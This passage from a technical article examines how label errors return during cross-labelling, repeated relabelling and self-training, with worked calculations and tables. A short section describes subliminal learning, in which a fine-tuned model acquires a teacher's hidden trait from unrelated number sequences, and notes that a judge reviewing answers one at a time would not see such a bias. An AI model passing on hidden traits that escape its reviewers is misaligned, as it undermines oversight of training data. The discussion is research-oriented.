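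They confirmed the route by attacking the 25 models before the final training step. As the proof requires, the models' predictions on the mislabelled image itself did not reveal whether it had been in the dataset, but their predictions on its nearest neighbour in the dataset did. The split worked as guaranteed, yet information about the wrong label still reached the final model through a similar image.

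### Traits in unrelated text

Written answers contain no explicit probabilities, but a model trained on them can still pick up traits that the text doesn't mention. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told a language model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on these sequences, which did not mention cats, sometimes acquired the obsession and gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

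Cloud and colleagues studied this effect between models with a shared starting point. The two models in cross-labelling usually share a starting point too, because both are copies of the same pretrained model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights, so the effect may depend on how developers fine-tune their models.

A love of cats is a general tendency, so the experiment is more relevant to systematic errors than to memorized labels for single examples. If a supervisor's demonstrations give the first model a bias, the second could pick it up from answers that look unbiased, and a judge who reads those answers one at a time would not notice it.

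### A round trip between two halves

Suppose a developer repeats cross-labelling with the same two halves, A and B, and replaces every label each time. After one round, A's labels come from B's original labels, and B's come from A's. In the second round, a model trained on B's new labels relabels A. Because B's new labels came from A's original ones, A's labels now depend only on the labels A started with.

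Nearest-neighbour averaging shows how much of an example's own label comes back. Suppose the examples are essays with scores, and each model gives an essay the average score of the k most similar essays in its training half. Take an essay i in half A:

1. In the first round, an essay j in B gets the average of its k nearest neighbours in A. If i is one of them, i's original score has a weight of 1/k in j's new score.
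2. In the second round, i gets the average of the new scores of its k nearest neighbours in B. Each of these has a weight of 1/k.

An essay in B returns i's original score only if the two are mutual neighbours, meaning that each is among the other's k nearest in the opposite half. With m mutual neighbours, the weight of i's original score in its own new score is

m × (1/k) × (1/k) = m/k².

Since m cannot exceed k, this weight is at most 1/k. That is also the weight in an in-sample prediction, where the essay counts as one of its own k neighbours.

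| Neighbours averaged (k) | Mutual neighbours (m) | Own weight after one round | Own weight after two rounds | Own weight in-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 9 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

With k = 1, the wrong label returns in full if the mislabelled cat and a photograph in B are each other's nearest neighbours. The photograph in B gets the label "dog" from the cat, and the cat then gets it back from that photograph. This happens with hard labels as well as soft ones. With larger k the effect is small, but a model with larger k memorizes little in the first place.

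Linear regression is a less obvious case because it doesn't pass labels back and forth between neighbours. The model trained on A gives B labels that lie exactly on its own fitted function. If B has enough examples to determine the coefficients, a model trained on those labels learns the same function and gives A the same predictions that the first model would have made in-sample.

The second round therefore cancels the split and leaves the developer worse off than with no split. With 100 coefficients and 1,000 examples, an unsplit regression gives each example's own label an average weight of 0.1. In the round trip, the original model trained on only 500 examples, so the average weight is 0.2.

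A neural network that closely imitates its teacher would behave in much the same way. If training on B's new labels produces a near-copy of the model trained on A, it will repeat many of the errors the first model memorized. Soft labels make this more likely because they help a student copy its teacher.

### Redrawn halves

A possible remedy is to split the data at random again before each round. Suppose two photographs are each other's nearest neighbours in the whole dataset, and the models use k = 1. The photographs exchange labels whenever they are in different halves. With fixed halves, this happens in every round or in none, so the photographs have a 1/2 chance of getting their original labels back after two rounds. If the developer redraws the halves, that chance falls to 1/4, because the photographs have to be separated both times.

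The original label is more likely to return when there are more folds, because similar examples end up in different folds more often. The table gives the probability that the label has returned after two rounds, ignoring routes through other photographs.

| Folds | Same folds in both rounds | Folds redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 80% | 64% |
| 10 | 90% | 81% |

Redrawing the split each round helps most when there are two halves and several rounds. If the two photographs land in the same half even once, a model trained only on other photographs labels them both, and their original labels are unlikely to return. After four rounds, the probability that the two have never shared a half is 50% if the halves are fixed but only about 6% if the developer redraws them each round.

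For a model that averages, redrawing the halves each round cuts the weight of an essay's own score in its new label by about half. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between 20 essays, ten in each half. With fixed halves, each essay's own score has a weight of 10 × (1/10)² = 0.1 after two rounds. With redrawn halves, only about half of the ten essays opposite it in the second round were also opposite it in the first, so the average weight is about 0.05.

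Yuan and colleagues got slightly better results with a single partition, but this is not evidence against redrawing. Both of their networks label the entire dataset, so each example's old label already influences its new one in the first round, and redrawing the halves has no separation to protect.

### Parts that no earlier model has touched

Redrawing the split only makes a removed error less likely to return. To rule out a return, a developer has to ensure that no model in the sequence learned from the old label of the example being relabelled, either directly or through another example's new label.

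Haase-Schütz and colleagues make this argument for their chain of fragments, which never returns to an earlier fragment. When two halves take turns, the network that labels one half may never have trained on it, but that network's training labels came from a network that did. In a chain, the labels of earlier fragments have no connection with the next fragment. Haase-Schütz and colleagues therefore prefer the chain in principle, but note that it needs more data and that alternating halves may do better when data are scarce.

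A developer who has labels for the whole dataset does not have to discard most of them, as the chain does, but can instead hold out one fold from the entire procedure:

1. Divide the data into five folds and set one aside.
2. Cross-label the other four folds, using two halves.
3. Train a model on these four refined folds and use it to label the fold set aside.
4. Repeat this for each of the other folds, starting from the original labels every time.

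Every example then gets a label from two rounds of relabelling, and none of the models involved has learned from that example's old label. The independence guarantee holds just as it does after one round of ordinary cross-fitting.

The procedure takes as much training as eight models on the full dataset, the same as two ordinary rounds with five folds. But each first-round model trains on 40% of the data instead of 80%. Each further round would need another level of splitting, which would leave even less data for the earliest models.

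### Retraining from scratch and keeping the original labels

Haase-Schütz and colleagues also start every network from new random weights, so that no network carries over what an earlier one memorized. This is necessary for the separation because a network trained on A and then on B could still reproduce A's original labels when used to relabel A.

But retraining does not stop errors from returning through the labels. The nearest-neighbour models in the calculation above share no weights, yet the cat's label still comes back.

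The effect of keeping the original labels depends on how the developer uses them. If every relabelling model trains on the original labels of the other half, an error in one half cannot pass to the other and back. Later rounds then repeat the first one with different random starting weights. A developer can average the repeated predictions to make them more stable, but the labels do not improve from one round to the next.

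Mixing the original label into each new one has the opposite effect. Let β be the weight of the prediction and 1 − β the weight of the original label. With fixed halves and nearest-neighbour averaging, the original label's total weight after two rounds is

(1 − β) + β²m/k².

With β = 0.6 and five neighbours, three of them mutual, this is 0.4 + 0.36 × 0.12, or about 0.44. Nearly all of it comes from mixing in the original label, so redrawing the halves would make little difference. If the developer mixes in the current label instead, the first term shrinks to (1 − β)² and the total falls to about 0.20.

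CrossSplit could let errors return either way, because it mixes the given label into its soft labels and keeps its halves fixed. Even so, its networks usually reproduced few wrong labels after the warm-up, perhaps because the method gives more weight to predictions that contradict the given label.

A confidence filter also keeps some of the original labels. Haase-Schütz and colleagues replace a label only if the model's confidence in its prediction exceeds a threshold. This limits how far a wrong prediction can spread, but a wrong label that stays in place continues to influence every later round. The results depended heavily on the threshold, and for MNIST without a split, thresholds of 0.5 and above brought no improvement.

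### Rounds of iterative label refinement

Errors are less likely to return in iterative label refinement. The new labels are written answers without probabilities. Ye and colleagues also cap replacements, so at least 85% of the original demonstrations remain after the first round.

Suppose the demonstration for a mathematics problem in half A contains a memorized error, and the first round replaces it with a correct answer. For the error to return, four things have to happen:

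- The model trained on A repeats the error in an answer to a similar problem in B.
- The judge prefers that answer to the existing demonstration.
- The model trained on B learns the error and makes it again on the original problem in A.
- The judge prefers the wrong answer to the correct one already there.

If the steps were independent and each had a 20% probability, the error would return about once in 600 cases. They are not independent, because a judge who accepts a particular mistake once will probably accept it again, and a mistake that fits several problems is partly systematic. Redrawing the halves can break the link between the two problems, but it cannot stop a mistake that both models make and the judge accepts.

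Replacing demonstrations without a judge removes two of these obstacles, so returning errors may be another reason models got worse in that experiment.

A developer can measure whether errors return by planting some, much as Aerni and colleagues did to test privacy. Before the first round, the developer changes a few hundred class labels to random wrong classes and records a second random wrong class for each example as a control. After each round, the developer counts how many of these examples have the planted class and how many have the control class. Neither class follows a pattern in the inputs, so a model without access to the planted labels should choose both equally often. If the two counts match after the first round but the planted classes are more common after the second, errors are returning through the other half.

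## When is relabelling safe without a split?

A model that memorizes little usually does better without a split, which probably explains why unsplit relabelling won on MNIST. Developers can limit memorization without splitting the data by averaging many models, adding regularization or stopping training early.

### Stable models

Algorithmic stability describes how much a model's predictions change when one training example is removed or replaced. Feldman and Zhang's memorization value measures how much including an example in training raises the chance that the model predicts that example's label. A model that gives 25 near-identical photographs their average label is fairly stable, because each label has only 1/25 of the weight, but a model that copies the nearest label is not.

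Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022), in *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators*, prove that sufficiently stable models need no split in double machine learning, where predictions help to estimate a single number such as the effect of a treatment. Let ĝ be the model trained on all n examples, and ĝ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ the model trained after replacing example i with a new one. Roughly, the condition is

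typical size of ĝ(x) − ĝ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾(x) = o(n^(−1/2)),

both at example i and at new inputs. The notation means that the change shrinks faster than 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, replacing one should move the predictions by much less than 0.01. The formula for the effect must still be orthogonal, and the model's error must still shrink faster than n^(−1/4), as with cross-fitting. The stability rate cannot be relaxed in general, because Chen and colleagues construct a case where the change is exactly of order 1/√n and the key step of the proof fails.

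Bagging can make each example's influence shrink faster than 1/√n, even with models that memorize. It trains many copies of a model on random subsamples of m of the n training examples and averages their predictions. Each example appears in a fraction m/n of the subsamples, so its influence is at most of order m/n. This shrinks faster than 1/√n if m grows more slowly than √n.

The simulations used bagged nearest-neighbour models, in which each copy repeats the value of the most similar example in its subsample, so an example's own value has a weight of m/n in its in-sample prediction. The table shows results from 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 examples and one control variable.

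| Subsample size | Own weight, no split | Bias, no split | Bias, two folds | 95% intervals containing the true effect, no split | The same, two folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 94.6% | 92.2% |
| About 534 | 0.53 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 88.3% | 84.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0% | 81.7% |

The unsplit version was slightly better with small subsamples. But when the subsamples were as large as the dataset, every copy reproduced its training values exactly, and the unsplit estimate was useless.

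The middle row would be a misleading guide to relabelling. A weight of 0.53 shrinks the unexplained parts of the treatment and the outcome by the same factor, which cancels when the method compares them. Relabelling has no such cancellation, and a classifier that gives each photograph's own label 53% of the vote reproduces every wrong label.

### Retraining on a model's own predictions

To correct a label it trained on, a model does not need to ignore that label. The other examples only have to outweigh it. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, analyse this for a linear classifier and two classes, +1 and −1. The classes lie on opposite sides of a boundary, at a distance of at least γ from it, and the remaining features are random noise. The supervisor flips each label with probability p, independently of the others.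 From the noisy labels ŷⱼ, the first classifier computes

θ₀ = (1/n) Σⱼ ŷⱼxⱼ,

and it predicts the sign of x·θ₀. A second classifier uses the same formula with these predictions in place of the noisy labels.

The score of a training example i has two parts:

xᵢ·θ₀ = ŷᵢ‖xᵢ‖²/n + (1/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ ŷⱼ(xⱼ·xᵢ).

The first part is the pull of the example's own label, which is about d/n when there are d features of variance 1. The second part is the pull of the other examples, which on average favours the correct class in proportion to (1 − 2p)γ².

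One illustration has 50 features, 300 examples and 40% wrong labels. An example's own label has a pull of about 0.2. The average pull of the other examples' labels ranges from 0.3 near the boundary to 1.5 far from it, with random variation of about 0.4. The first classifier therefore corrects most wrong labels far from the boundary, and retraining raises test accuracy from 89% to 97.7%. When the classes are closer together, the average pull of the other labels ranges only from 0.18 to 0.9, and accuracy stays at 68%.

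The theorem covers large datasets with many features. If γ and the variance of the noise are fixed, retraining improves accuracy when p is close enough to one half and, up to constant factors,

(d/(1 − 2p)²) log(d/(1 − 2p)²) ≲ n ≲ d²/(1 − 2p)².

With too few examples, the first classifier is no more accurate than its labels. Das and colleagues suspect that the upper limit comes from their method of proof. Retraining helps most when many labels are wrong, because the first classifier's error bound depends on (1 − 2p)² and the second's on 1 − 2p. At p = 0.45, these expressions equal 0.01 and 0.1.

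The experiments trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 images with labels randomized to protect privacy, and used 5,000 correctly labelled images to decide when to stop training. One version of retraining used all the predicted labels, and another kept only the examples where the prediction matched the given label. The second version is an in-sample counterpart of noisy cross-validation.

| Data | Given labels correct | Predicted labels correct | Correct where they match | Test accuracy, no retraining | Retrained on all predictions | Retrained on matches |
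|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.6% | 59.3% | 76.2% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.1% | 81.6% | 92.7% | 79.1% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.7% | 89.3% | 95.9% | 85.2% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.3% | 50.9% | 91.6% | 44.5% | 47.0% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.1% | 66.5% | 94.8% | 55.8% | 57.0% | 59.5% |

In the third row, the network was right on 89.3% of its training images but only 85.2% of new ones. Out-of-fold predictions would probably have been no better than 85.2%, so a split would have produced worse labels overall. A given label is useful evidence when most given labels are right. But predictions matched the given labels on 76% of the images, and 4.1% of these matching labels were wrong, so the network reproduced about 13% of all the wrong labels. It is unknown how many of these errors a held-out model would also have made.

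Memorization still reduced accuracy in a larger network. In the fourth row's setting, ResNet-34, which has nearly twice as many parameters, reached only 37.5% before retraining and 43.9% after retraining on matches.

### When repeated retraining begins to hurt

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explain why retraining on in-sample predictions can reduce overfitting. Their model finds the simplest function that fits the labels to within a fixed tolerance. The labels can be written as a sum of patterns over the training examples. Strong patterns are shared by many similar examples, while weak ones distinguish individual examples. Each fit multiplies a pattern of strength d by

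d/(c + d),

where c depends on the tolerance and changes from round to round. If c stayed at 1, a pattern of strength 9 would keep 90% of its size after one fit and 73% after three. A pattern of strength 0.25 would keep 20% and then 0.8%. Random label errors are spread over all the patterns, most of them weak, so the first few rounds mainly remove errors. Later rounds also erode the correct patterns, until the model predicts zero everywhere.

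A model that fits every label exactly has c = 0, so every factor is 1. The labels stay the same no matter how many times the model relabels its own training data.

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) calculates when further rounds of self-training begin to hurt in linear regression with more features than examples. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case with twice as many features as examples and one dominant feature direction, which carries the signal.

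| Rounds of retraining | Error from lost signal | Random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

Wu and colleagues assume new inputs in every round, so no model relabels an input it trained on. Three rounds are best in this setting, so too many rounds can do harm even when memorized labels cannot return directly. The same U-shaped curve appeared with a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10 at a moderate noise level, while heavier noise made more rounds worthwhile. Wu and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the best stopping point from the original noisy labels.

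*The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for linear classifiers that reuse the same inputs. With 40% of labels flipped and at least ten examples per feature, three rounds of relabelling brought the error close to that of a classifier trained on correct labels. Medium-sized datasets improved most, because small ones gave poor predictions and large ones left little to improve. With very strong regularization and too few examples, endless retraining leaves the classifier no better than guessing. Hard labels gave most of the benefit in most settings, so developers can often avoid soft labels, and the traces they carry, with little loss of accuracy. These calculations use a method from statistical physics and are not yet a rigorous proof.

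A developer can keep the given labels and combine them with the predictions. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (Javanmard, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the best combination for two classes, which multiplies the odds from each source. Suppose a given label of "dog" is right with probability 0.55, and the prediction based on the other examples gives "cat" a probability of 0.8. The combined odds for "cat" are (0.8/0.2) × (0.45/0.55) = 3.3, or a probability of 77%.

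This calculation would count the given label twice if the prediction already contained it. The theoretical version of the method therefore subtracts the contribution of each example's own label from its prediction. In Das and colleagues' classifier, that contribution is d/n times the example's training target. In large datasets, the correction has the same effect as drawing new inputs each round. It can replace a split in this linear model because the size of the contribution is known, which is not generally true of a neural network.

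Even the best combination can make an already good model worse. But with 45% of labels flipped, ten rounds raised accuracy on chest X-rays from 64.6% to 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for retraining on predictions alone. On photographs of two noodle soups, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 76.6%, compared with 62.6% for predictions alone. These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of up to 6 points.

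### Stopping before memorization

Early stopping works for much the same reason as retraining. In a linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error, the share of a pattern that the model has learned after t steps is

1 − (1 − ηd)ᵗ,

where d is the pattern's strength and η the step size. With ηd = 0.1 for a strong pattern and 0.001 for a weak one, the model has learned 96% of the strong pattern and 3% of the weak one after 30 steps. After 3,000 steps, it has learned 95% of the weak pattern too. In between, its in-sample predictions contain most of what the examples have in common and few of their individual errors. Du and colleagues' addition model seems to have been at such a stage before it memorized the wrong sums.

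The developer still has to find that stage, and a small held-out set of noisy labels may be enough. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the errors are spread evenly over the other classes, and the model has accuracy a, it agrees with the held-out labels at a rate of

a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε/(c − 1),

where c is the number of classes. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, raising accuracy from 70% to 90% raises agreement from 43% to 54%. Agreement and accuracy therefore peak at the same time. This is a split too, but it may take only a tenth of the data. It works less well with systematic errors, since a model can improve its agreement by learning them. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, stopping by the supervisor's labels gave only a third of the benefit of stopping by correct ones.

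Early stopping also prevents useful memorization. A model that has not yet memorized an annotator's mistake has probably not learned rare, correctly labelled examples either, such as the only hairless cat in a dataset, so replacing every label with the model's prediction may make a correct label wrong.

When relabelling is repeated, the length of each round also matters. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) compares 3, 10 and 50 training passes between rounds of labelling speech for emotion and emphasis. With 50 passes, the emotion labels became much less accurate than the initial model's, and in one test on emphasis the F1 score fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten passes gave the most consistent results.

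### Using class proportions instead of a split

*Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* changes the training objective instead of splitting the data. A language model sorts texts into a mostly positive set and a mostly negative set. A classifier learns from both sets, then relabels all the texts, including those it trained on.

Suppose 80% of the texts in the first set are really positive, and 30% of those in the second. For any quantity, such as the classifier's loss if every text had the label "positive", let M₁ and M₂ be its averages over the two sets, and P and N its averages over truly positive and truly negative texts. Then

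M₁ = 0.8P + 0.2N and M₂ = 0.3P + 0.7N,

so P = 1.4M₁ − 0.4M₂ and N = 1.6M₂ − 0.6M₁.

The developer can therefore estimate the loss on truly positive and truly negative texts without knowing which texts they are. On average, fitting a wrong label no longer improves the objective, so this correction replaces the split. The developer still has to estimate the proportions, and 50 correctly labelled examples were enough for that.

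The correction is exact only on average. A flexible classifier can exploit the subtracted terms in a particular dataset and push the estimated loss below zero, so the method penalizes negative values. It also limits training to three passes and keeps the version with the lowest loss on a validation set.

The equations assume that positive texts in the two sets are alike. If the language model misses all sarcastic complaints, the complaints in the negative set differ from those in the positive set, and the classifier can learn the same mistake. Splitting would not remove that error either.

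Over five rounds, the method improved accuracy on most tasks, including two where ordinary training on the same initial labels performed poorly. It improved little on a fake-news task where the initial labels were about 60% accurate. The published version, *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, also reports that the method successfully refined generated text. The main experiments do not include out-of-fold relabelling, so they do not show whether a split would have improved the results further.

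### A test for whether to split

A developer can measure the benefit of a split on a few hundred examples known to have wrong labels, along with some known to have correct ones:

1. Leave the known errors in the data, divide the data into two halves, and train a model on each half with the planned settings.
2. Have each model predict labels for both halves.
3. Count how often the wrong labels return in-sample and how often they return out of fold.
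4. Count how often each kind of prediction spoils a correct label.

The difference between the two return rates estimates the share of wrong labels that a split would keep from returning. The out-of-fold rate shows the share that would return anyway. Both rates come from the same two models, so differences in the amount of training data do not affect the comparison. With 300 known errors and return rates of 50% and 30%, the 20-point difference has a standard error of about 4 points.

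A split can greatly lower the return rate without improving the labels overall. Suppose there are two classes, 20% of the labels are wrong, and the split lowers the return rate from 50% to 30% but raises the share of correct labels that relabelling makes wrong from 3% to 8%. The new error rate is 12.4% both without the split (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.03) and with it (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.08). Before choosing, the developer should also test a model trained on all the data, since unsplit relabelling would use that model.

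Real errors are better for this test than planted random ones. Planted errors can reveal memorization, but not how many of the supervisor's systematic errors would remain after a split. For written answers, the developer has to count a mistake as repeated even when the model words it differently.

For language models fine-tuned for only a few passes, little is known about how much more often wrong labels return in-sample than out of fold. Borkar and colleagues counted only exact copies after one pass, and Li and colleagues compared the losses on right and wrong labels after six. Neither Ye and colleagues nor *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* reports the two rates. The difference is probably small after one pass and larger with more passes or bigger models.

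A single training run can give a first estimate. During the first pass, the developer records the model's prediction for each known error just before training on it, and again at the end of the pass. The first prediction is effectively out-of-fold, because the model has not yet seen the label. Known errors placed near the end of the pass give the fairest comparison, since the model has trained on nearly the same data both times.
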